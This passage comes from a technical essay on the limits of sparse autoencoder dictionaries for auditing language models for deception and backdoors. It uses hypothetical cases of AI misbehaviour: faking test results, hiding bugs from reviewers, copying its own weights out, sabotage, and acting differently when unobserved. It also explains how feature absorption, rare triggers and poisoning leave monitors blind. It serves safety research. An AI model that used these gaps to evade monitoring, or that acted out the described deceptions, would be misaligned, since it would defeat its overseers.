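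Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. The ablation no longer had a significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction. The "short" latent was representing part of what the general "starts with S" latent would otherwise represent, an effect they call absorption. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

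The proof that training favours absorption also applies to deception. Suppose a model has two orthogonal unit directions, f₁ for deceiving the user and f₂ for faking test results. Faking test results is a way of deceiving the user, so whenever f₂ is present, f₁ is too. The activation is f₁ for an ordinary lie and f₁ + f₂ for a faked test result.

Now take an SAE with two latents and a number δ between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption. The encoder measures latent 1 along f₁ − δf₂ and latent 2 along f₂. The decoder adds f₁ for latent 1 and f₂ + δf₁ for latent 2. On a faked test result, latent 1 then has activity 1 − δ and latent 2 has activity 1, so the reconstruction is

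(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exact for every δ. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the two activities, 2 − δ, which is smallest when δ = 1.

| What the model is doing | "Deception" latent, δ = 0 | "Faked results" latent, δ = 0 | "Deception" latent, δ = 1 | "Faked results" latent, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Telling an ordinary lie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Faking test results | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

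With full absorption, the "deception" latent is inactive when the model deceives someone about its tests. Every passage that activates this latent involves deception, so an auditor who reads the strongest examples will find the label convincing. The second latent is active, but the passages that activate it are all about test results, so a labeller might well call it "software testing". An auditor who monitors only the first latent gets no warning. Ablating the first latent during the deception changes nothing, because its activation is already zero.

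The example assumes that the special case never occurs without the general one. In a toy experiment where the special case sometimes occurred alone, Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption. When both features were present, the general latent was still active, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A monitor that responds only to unusually strong activity could miss this weaker activity too.

The activation still contains the information, since measuring it directly along f₁ gives 1 for both kinds of deception. Chanin and colleagues saw something similar with spelling, where simple classifiers trained on labelled activations detected first letters better than the corresponding latents in any of the SAEs. It is hard to know how many gaps a real "deception" latent has, because deceit, unlike spelling or Arabic script, is not easy to check automatically.

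### Circles and curves

All of this assumes that each feature has a single direction, but Engels and colleagues argue that some features need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude form a reducible feature if they vary independently, but position on a circle is irreducible because each coordinate constrains the other.

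To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters of similar directions and ranked the clusters by how irreducible they looked. The cluster for days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. The researchers found few other interpretable clusters, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

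Later work treats circles as one case of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can capture a manifold. It can use a small group of latents whose combinations contain the whole shape, or it can cover the shape in pieces, with each latent responding to one stretch. Two good dictionaries could therefore represent the same circle differently. In the first kind, a single latent gives only partial information about where a point lies on the circle, just as the horizontal position of a clock hand only partly determines where the hand points.

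Even the best-known circular feature, the days of the week, may not be a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a ring through Llama-3.1-8B's representations of the seven days and moved an early-layer activation around it in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the representation towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between days stand for times of day. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but specific clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts.

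Gupta and colleagues then had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves. Moving the day's representation along the ring had almost no effect on the predicted hour, while moving it off the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If they are right, a dictionary with one latent per day describes the model fairly well, and describing the states as a continuous ring adds positions that the model doesn't use.

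### Making dictionaries agree

Some researchers think the inconsistency between dictionaries is largely fixable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should routinely measure consistency and select for it. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between paired latents from two dictionaries. SAEs that keep only the k largest entries of the code scored about 0.80 on a language model's activations.

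This is more consistent with Paulo and Belrose than it seems. If half the pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but a cutoff of 0.7 would count only half of the latents as shared.

Song and colleagues also draw on a theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its entries. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most k dictionary directions. No two different codes with at most k active entries may produce the same activation. The data must also include a suitable set of examples, and the theorem guarantees that one exists with

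n = k · C(m, k)²

members, where m is the size of the dictionary and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of its entries. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, n is about 10³⁶³. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a synthetic test with 16 true features, Song and colleagues recovered them almost perfectly (a score of 0.97) from 50,000 examples, when the formula gives 940,800. But real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem's conditions fail for language models even with unlimited data.

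The choice of SAE also matters, though results differ on which is best. In the same synthetic test, the classic design, which penalizes the sum of the code, was much worse at recovering the true features. On real models, Paulo and Belrose found the classic design more stable across seeds, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, under 1% of the classic design's latents were unstable, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a top-k SAE with similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those most likely to recur, and retraining briefly. The resulting dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations about as well.

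Checking whether latents recur across training runs can reveal problems that aren't apparent from their descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well, but most of the latents failed to recur. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, however, recurrence can't establish that a latent means what its label says. For example, absorption lowers the training loss, so every run could learn a "deception" latent that misses the same cases.

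### Going back to neurons

Another response is to use the model's own neurons instead of learned dictionaries. Neurons are the same for every auditor, require no extra training, and leave no reconstruction error. The usual objection was that a behaviour involves too many neurons for anyone to follow.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this objection rested partly on which values researchers had measured. Each layer of a language model has a block, called an MLP, that computes neuron activations and then mixes them into an output vector. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the entries of the output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations, where the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

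Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". They ranked the neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. With a better way of estimating influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons nearly eliminated it. Circuits of the same size made from SAE latents did no better. In a second test, small groups of neurons encoded intermediate steps of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

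Together with Shone and Dunlap's and Cammarata's results on single neurons, this makes neurons a serious alternative to learned dictionaries. But a list of neurons, like a list of the bytes in a program, doesn't show which groups form a meaningful unit, and even subject-verb agreement takes 200 neurons. In the month example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the same neurons do the adding for months and for ordinary sums, so an auditor who looked for "month" neurons in that part of the model would find neurons for addition. MLP neurons also don't cover how attention moves information between tokens.

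### Whether an audit needs a unique list

Leask and colleagues illustrate their argument with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Someone who wants to detect every blue object has to monitor one latent in the small SAE and three in the larger one. Either SAE works, as long as the person recognises all the relevant latents.

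The same is true of most uses of a feature audit. A lead that exposes a fault is just as useful if another dictionary would have described it differently. Many different sets of latents could each respond to every kind of harmful reasoning, and a detector trained directly on activations could catch some of the kinds that a set misses.

Claims about what is absent from the model are more sensitive to the choice of dictionary. Whether there is a "deception" latent can depend on the dictionary's size and seed. Absorption can also make it look as if deception features take no part in a circuit when they do. In the example of the faked test results, a diagram of the active latents would show the "deception" latent contributing nothing to the model's report, even though the "faked results" latent carried the deception direction into it. To make a claim of absence safely, an auditor would have to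 show that it holds for the directions themselves, regardless of how a dictionary assigns them to latents.

Without a single list, auditors also lack a convenient way to tell when they are finished. If there were one list and SAEs converged on it, new runs would eventually find nothing new. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly as they added seeds, and the curve that best fitted their data levelled off above zero. Some of those extra latents are probably new axes for regions that earlier dictionaries already covered, and others may be concepts that every earlier run missed, but auditors can't tell which are which by counting latents.

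## Completeness: what a feature dictionary leaves out

Researchers usually judge how much a dictionary leaves out by its reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Dividing the average squared error by the variance of the activations gives the share of variance unexplained. This number is easy to compute and generally falls as dictionaries grow. But a dictionary can leave very little variance unexplained and still lack the features an auditor most needs.

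### Activations, inputs and layers

A dictionary is complete over activations if it captures everything relevant to alignment in every activation the model produces on the text researchers test. It is complete over inputs if it also does this on untested text, including text from situations in which the model would misbehave. A set of dictionaries is complete over layers if everything relevant happens in at least one part of the network that a dictionary covers.

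High explained variance implies none of these. It is an average over tokens, so it can be high even if the SAE fails completely on a few of them. Even where the SAE rebuilds 99% of an activation, the model's behaviour may depend on the other 1%. Researchers measure explained variance on a sample of text, usually similar to the training text, and other text may activate features that the sample did not. They also measure it one layer at a time. In the month example, a dictionary for an early layer could rebuild the representation of August perfectly and have no latent for 14, because the model has not added the numbers yet.

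The dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* cover only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They are trained on the running total of everything that the layers up to that point have produced. Anthropic's researchers chose this total partly because a model may spread one feature over several layers. The total includes the pieces produced so far, but not those that later layers add. The researchers thought that finding all the features in all the layers with their methods would take much more compute than training the model had.

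### One token in a billion

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and, when active, carries a share s of the squared activation. If the dictionary has nothing for this feature, and its direction is at right angles to the others, the unexplained share rises by about p × s. For a feature that is active on one token in a billion and carries a tenth of the squared activation,

p × s = 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻¹⁰

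A dictionary that explains 99.9% of the variance leaves 10⁻³ unexplained, so it could be missing ten million features (10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁷) that each account for 10⁻¹⁰ of the variance. Each of these features carries a tenth of the total when it is active, which makes it unusually prominent, since a typical activation in Claude 3 Sonnet uses somewhat under 300 latents. It adds little to the average because it is almost never active.

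An auditor with such a good dictionary could catch these features by checking the error on each token. When one of them is active, the error is about 10% of the squared activation, a hundred times the average. Even if all ten million were missing, an error this large would occur on only about one token in a hundred. But real dictionaries have much larger errors. The ones for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained on average. An extra 10% would be hard to notice against that.

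### What the error contains

The importance of the unexplained part depends on what it contains. One test is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute, so by this measure, leaving out the unexplained part was equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute.

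An older metric makes the loss in the same experiment look trivial. It compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero, and by this measure the dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. Even a poor reconstruction scores well, because setting the activation to zero damages the model so badly.

Gao and colleagues also found that error falls predictably as dictionaries grow, but a curve that levels off above zero fits the results much better than one that falls to zero. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. If the remaining error is noise, a dictionary of features should leave it out, and the error is less worrying than it looks. They found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

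Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the error consists of in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation, and it predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. A linear map can do this if the SAE has neglected whole directions, so Engels and colleagues think the predictable part includes the features that a larger SAE would learn, and this part does shrink as dictionaries grow.

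The other part, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across SAEs of very different sizes but similar sparsity. New SAEs trained on it alone learned less interpretable latents, but leaving it out still worsened the model's predictions about as much, for its size, as leaving out the linear part. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, widening a dictionary will add missing features but leave part of the error in place, and an auditor will have no latents to describe that part.

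Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error somewhat by using the outputs of SAEs from earlier in the network. This suggests that one layer's dictionary can capture some of what another's misses, which is another reason not to rely on a single layer.

### How large a dictionary rare concepts need

Reconstruction error doesn't show which concepts a dictionary is missing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested for missing concepts using ones the model demonstrably knew. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming a concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. They had the model describe what activates each latent, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but its largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60%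 of the boroughs.

About 65% of those 34 million latents were "dead", meaning they were never active over ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live ones. Most dead latents are probably useless, but the test can also mislabel working latents for rare features. A working latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would be counted as dead 99% of the time.

The researchers then took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequent concepts nearly always had their own latent, while rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. If this pattern continues, a dictionary would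 need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The table below applies this rule to features of different rarity. It keeps the assumption that a feature accounts for a tenth of the squared activation when active, and uses the GPT-4 dictionary's 40 billion training tokens as an example training set.

| Feature is active on | Added error if it is missing | Occurrences in 40 billion tokens | Live latents needed |
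|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1 million | 10⁻⁷ | 40,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 token in 100 million | 10⁻⁹ | 400 | about 100 million |
| 1 token in 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 40 | about 1 billion |
| 1 token in 100 billion | 10⁻¹² | 0.4 on average | about 100 billion |

Olah argued in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that Claude probably has at least a hundred times as many features as these dictionaries contain, most of them correspondingly rarer. The dictionaries had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places. He called the missing features the "dark matter" of neural networks and thought that, barring a breakthrough, features below some frequency may be impossible to extract.

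However, *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that a concept without its own latent can still show up as a combination of others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Similarly, a model that plans to hide a bug from its reviewers might activate latents for software bugs, concealment and code review, which are all common in ordinary text. An auditor who monitors for the right combinations could notice the plan without a latent for it, but one who checks latents one at a time could easily dismiss each of them.

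### Scaling and recovery since 2024

The rule of one live latent per concept may be too optimistic. Researchers choose a dictionary's width, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so the width is not an estimate of how many features the model has. It may also differ from the number of features the SAE finds.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. If every feature is a single direction, the SAE does best by giving one latent to each of the most common features, and a larger SAE also covers rarer ones. But if a common feature is a curve or surface, the SAE can keep lowering its loss by using more latents to cover that feature in ever smaller pieces, leaving none for rarer features.

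Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a tenfold increase in latents yields about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

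Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this situation. Their best evidence against it comes from artificial surfaces on which a feature varies in strength as well as in kind, which they consider more realistic. On these surfaces, SAEs used about two latents per dimension and no more, leaving the rest free for other features. The 3 million figure therefore illustrates what could happen and is not an estimate for any existing dictionary.

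Ordinary training also learns rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average update to the matching dictionary direction shrinks in proportion to how often the feature is active. A feature active on one token in a billion gets a thousandth of the average update of an equally badly learned feature active on one token in a million. The paper's training method, BeFOND, divides this factor out and improves the learning of rare features. One of its tests uses a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features and as many latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that other researchers have had some success with collecting extra text about rare concepts or changing the loss to emphasise them. With these methods, the numbers in the table could be much too high, but the methods can't help with a feature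 that never occurs in the dictionary's training data.

Synthetic tests like this are useful because researchers know which features an SAE should find. In experiments by Lamsiyah and colleagues with 128 known features, an SAE that kept the 20 largest entries of its code recovered 126 features, but the same design recovered only 30 when it kept 50 entries. Another method, which needs a rough estimate of how often features are active, recovered all 128 when its settings covered the full range of frequencies and only 5 when they did not. Nobody knows the correct settings for a language model, so an auditor can't tell which of these cases a real dictionary resembles.

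An SAE with lower reconstruction error may even recover fewer features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. With 13 latents active at a time, the error was 0.00031, but the SAE recovered only 11% of the features. The SAE recovered every feature with four active, though the error was 34 times as large. This makes sense because an SAE that can combine 13 directions to rebuild eight numbers can do so accurately without finding the directions of the true features. SAEs for language models normally use far fewer active latents than the model has dimensions, so the effect should be milder for them.

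Bal also compared a published GPT-2 dictionary with 83 concepts from unrelated areas and found a close match for seven. This doesn't mean that the dictionary missed the other 76, because a model as small as GPT-2 may not have a clean direction for every concept. In general, a failed match can mean either that the dictionary is incomplete or that the model never had the feature. Such tests also can only check concepts that somebody thought of.

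### Why rare features matter more in an audit

Most scientific questions about a model don't require its rarest features. Someone studying how a model handles grammar doesn't need its features for the streets of London, and Olah's note describes rare features as less important because they are uncommon. In an audit, however, a feature can be both very rare and very important. A model may hardly ever encounter a real opportunity to disable its monitoring, or a trigger phrase that somebody planted, but its behaviour when it does may matter more than its behaviour on the next billion tokens.

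The features may also be absent from the dictionary's training data. The training data for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries included no text in the conversation format that Anthropic had fine-tuned the model to use. Gao and colleagues trained their dictionaries on passages of 64 tokens. An agent might work for several hours, detect that nobody reads its logs, and change its plans. A 64-token passage is unlikely to put a model in that state, so a larger dictionary trained on the same passages wouldn't help.

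Some evidence suggests that dictionaries generalise beyond their training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that latents learned only from text also responded to images of the same things. A latent for security vulnerabilities was active both when people discussed vulnerabilities and on code that contained one. The researchers hoped that a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of a danger would therefore catch concrete instances of it. This is quite reassuring for dangers that people have written a great deal about, such as lying and sabotage, but less so for a motive or concept that arises from the model's own situation and has no close equivalent in human text.

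### Grosse's test for missing features

In his safety case, Grosse proposes an experiment to check that the dictionary covers rare enough features. The developers estimate B, the number of pretraining examples that is enough to instil a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that appears only in a certain context. They also estimate R, the number of times an SAE has to encounter a feature to learn it. They then train the dictionary on a random fraction f of the pretraining data, large enough that f × B ≥ R.

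For example, if a backdoor takes 250 examples to implant and the SAE needs 50 examples to learn a feature, a fifth of the data is enough. If the SAE needs 500, even a full pass through the data is not enough.

The test uses backdoors as a worst case. Grosse expects that someone designing a backdoor can instil it with fewer examples than misalignment would need to arise by accident. A dictionary that captures the backdoor's features should therefore also capture those of accidental misalignment.

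The first number is now fairly well known for simple behaviours. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016%.

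That is about one document per billion tokens. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a feature that is active only once per document, on the trigger. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a feature that stayed active for a whole document would occur on about one token in 620,000, and a dictionary with under a million live latents might include it. An auditor could therefore have a reasonable chance of finding the misbehaviour feature but almost no chance of finding the trigger feature. That would be enough to detect the misbehaviour once it had started, but not to predict it from the dictionary.

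The second number is harder to estimate, since it must depend on the SAE's design and on how strongly the feature is active. A random 40 billion tokens from the largest model's data would contain about 38 of the poisoned documents. The SAE would have to learn the feature from those 38 examples, when the model failed to learn the backdoor from 100. Finding a direction that the model already uses may well be easier than learning the behaviour, but it isn't obvious that 38 examples would be enough.

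Larger models make the test harder. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. If it were still 250 for a model trained on 26 trillion tokens, there would be about one document per 100 billion tokens, and a dictionary would need about 100 billion live latents to include the trigger feature. The required fraction of the data would still be a fifth, but that would now be over 5 trillion tokens. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models that Souly and colleagues tested.

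Grosse had doubts about the test from the start. He wrote that missing features seem hard to deal with, especially for backdoors planted by poisoning the data. The two numbers together might not let developers rule out missing features, or the test might require an unreasonable number of samples or latents. Later measurements suggest he was right to worry, at least about triggers.

It is also unclear whether backdoors are the worst case. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made a model act strategically would probably need more poisoned examples, which would make its features easier to find. But a fault can enter after pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned examples also determines whether an attack during fine-tuning succeeds, and those examples would not appear in the pretraining data used to train a dictionary.

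Misalignment can even arise without any examples of it, as in Wang and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. Their fairly small dictionary was enough to detect it because fine-tuning had strengthened a direction the original model already had. Faults that reuse common features are much easier to find than the ones Grosse's test is designed for, and nobody knows what share of faults do this.

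### Whether a harmful plan has to recur

Grosse limits the safety case's claim to reasoning that occurs "consistently enough to cause a bad outcome", so the dictionary does not have to catch every worrying thought. Sabotaging an organisation, for instance, may take many separate actions. One could argue that a plan that recurs often enough to do serious damage also recurs often enough for an SAE to learn it.

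This argument can work for harms that a model repeats often. As a rough example, suppose a company's model processes 10 trillion tokens a year and sabotages 1,000 pieces of code, with 1,000 tokens of relevant reasoning each time. That reasoning makes up a million tokens, or one in ten million. A dictionary with 12 million live latents, trained on a representative sample of that traffic, would have slightly better than even odds of containing a latent for it. Now suppose the model instead copies its own weights to an outside server once, after 1,000 tokens of planning. The planning makes up one token in ten billion, so the dictionary would need about ten billion live latents for similar odds. One successful copy could be as harmful as the thousand acts of sabotage, so the argument fails for any harm that a model can do in a single act.

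Even for the sabotage campaign, the calculation assumes that the dictionary is trained on deployment traffic, but an auditor has to train it before deployment. In Srivastava's example of a trigger that is rare in tests and common in deployment, a harmful plan could recur constantly once people used the model, yet never have appeared in the dictionary's training data. If developers kept retraining the dictionary on recent traffic, they might discover a campaign while it was under way. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't establish the safety case's claim that the model can't accomplish sabotage without setting off the monitoring.

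A better response is probably to make the rare situations common in the dictionary's training data. Auditors could stage opportunities to misbehave and add activations from model organisms that take them. If one token in 10,000 came from a model planning harm, even a small dictionary would have room for the relevant features. This largely removes the frequency problem for dangers that auditors can stage convincingly, but it does little for dangers that nobody has thought of, and finding those was one of the main reasons to enumerate features.

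## Faithfulness: whether the model computes with the features found

An auditor with a complete dictionary would still need to know whether the model computes with the features it lists. A latent can be active whenever the model deceives someone even if the model doesn't use that direction to deceive, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed without making the car move. This distinction matters most for claims about which features take part in a circuit, and least for monitoring.

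### Four claims about a latent

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that people often run together. For a latent labelled "deceiving the user", they are:

- Recovery: the latent's direction matches some real structure in the model's activations.
- Description: the label predicts when the latent is active.
- Use: the model computes with this direction when it deceives.
- Usefulness: the latent helps with some task, such as detecting lies or preventing them.

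Faithfulness is the claim about use, and none of the others implies it.

A latent can match a real structure that the model makes little use of. GPT-2's circle of months is an example, since the model can answer very few questions about months. A good description of a latent doesn't show that the model uses it either. Researchers test a description by comparing a text with the latent's activity on that text. Neither depends on what later layers do with the latent's direction, so the description could be perfect even if no later layer used that direction.

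Whether a feature is useful depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one project that removes language-related latents from text embeddings to improve multilingual search, and another that strengthens such latents to control which language a model writes in. Neither task requires knowing how the model itself chooses a language. In the second project, a much simpler direction, the difference between average activations, scored 84.5, while its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Even if they were, a higher score wouldn't show that the model uses the simpler direction.

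### Testing use by intervening

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation and observing the output, since correlations can't settle the question. One common test is activation patching. Suppose prompt A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and prompt B is "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on A, stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on B with that component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carried information about the city. A narrower version transfers only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) examines this version.

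With an SAE, the researcher edits the code from z to z′. Replacing the activation h with the edited reconstruction changes h by D(z′ − z) − e, where e is the reconstruction error, so the result combines the effect of the edit with the effect of deleting the error. The error-preserving edit, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), avoids this and leaves h unchanged when z′ = z.

Deleting the reconstruction error can have a very large effect. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced activations in Llama-3-8B with unedited SAE reconstructions. The model's top prediction stayed the same only 15% of the time at layer 12 and 67% of the time at layer 30. Someone who ablated a "deception" latent at layer 12 by swapping in the reconstruction would therefore see the top prediction change about 85% of the time even if the latent had no effect. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal selected active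 latents by the same rule for every SAE, regardless of the rule each had originally used, which may have made the damage worse than usual.

Even when the error is kept, the edited activation may be one that the model never produces by itself, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing the edit with edits of the same size in random directions, using values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated outputs. The measured effect can also depend on the prompt. In one study they review, an intervention on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B raised a classification score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

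### An edit that works by the wrong route

Even a well-controlled edit can change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues identified how this happens, and Lamsiyah and colleagues give a version with three numbers.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the output is the sum of the second and third. Coordinate 1 differs between prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. Coordinate 2 would affect the output, but it is normally zero. Coordinate 3 carries the signal the model uses. A researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the ignored coordinate 1 and the dormant coordinate 2 in equal parts.

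| Activation | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B, with v patched from A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt A, with v patched from B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The model never uses v, even though the patch flips the output both ways and so makes v appear both sufficient and necessary. The patch reads the difference between the prompts from coordinate 1 and writes it into coordinate 2, leaving coordinate 3 unchanged.

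Testing the two halves separately exposes the problem. Copying only coordinate 1 from A to B leaves the output at 0, because no later computation uses that coordinate. Copying only coordinate 2 also leaves the output at 0, because coordinate 2 is 0 in A. This check is easy here but harder in a real model, where the researcher first has to work out which parts of a direction have no effect on later layers.

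The mistake could matter a great deal in an audit. Suppose an output of 1 means that the model lies. Steering along v would turn lying on and off, and an auditor might reasonably choose v as a lie detector. If a new situation then produced the activation (0, 0, 1), the model would lie while the reading along v was zero.

It is unclear how often SAE latents have this problem. SAE training doesn't take the model's output into account, so there is no particular reason to expect it to favour such directions. The risk is probably greater when researchers select directions by their effects, as Wang and colleagues partly did when they used steering to choose their ten latents. Those latents are clearly useful for control, but that alone doesn't show that the fine-tuned models become malicious by using those directions.

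### When a feature that matters seems not to

Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses, because another pathway may have the same effect. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ both signal that the model should lie, and the output is min(1, x₁ + x₂). When both are active at strength 1, the output is 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each looks irrelevant when ablated alone, but removing both brings it to 0.

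An auditor could test features in pairs, but a dictionary of 2.1 million latents has about 2.2 trillion pairs, and a model might have three redundant pathways instead of two. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, which makes it harder to show that deception features play no part in a circuit.

Some proposed mechanisms have passed fairly demanding tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work on grammatical agreement that included the reconstruction errors as separate parts of the circuit and tested the circuit with controlled interventions. They regard this as evidence of a real mechanism on the tasks tested, though it may not carry over to other contexts. Grammar is convenient to test because a researcher can change "parent" to "parents" and know exactly what the model should do differently. It is much harder to construct two prompts that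 differ only in whether the model intends to deceive.

### Dictionaries of untrained networks

Another test of the evidence for a dictionary is whether a network that has learned nothing would produce similar evidence. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. They trained SAEs on the activations of the trained and randomised models, then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. To score a description, they gave a language model examples with certain tokens marked and asked it which marks fitted the description.

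For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents from the randomised networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation. The difference in scores between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models.

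A random network can give such results because its input already has a sparse structure. Each token enters as a fixed vector, so the input has the form x = Ez, where z is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WE)z

This has the same sparse code z but different directions. The nonlinear parts of the network complicate this, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers preserve the structure and may even strengthen it. An SAE can then find latents for individual words. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, for example, one latent responded to the word "papers", and its description correctly identified the word.

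Heap and colleagues note that one could call an SAE trained on a random network faithful, since it describes the little that the network does. They object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation. Also measuring the variety of tokens that each latent responds to helps to distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, while in randomised models they stay tied to one or a few. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

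An auditor can apply the same check to a "deception" latent. If the latent is active mainly on words such as "lie" and "trick", a random network might have a similar one. If it is active on many kinds of deceit described in different words, the model has probably learned something more general, though this doesn't show whether the model uses it to deceive.

### Dictionaries with random parts

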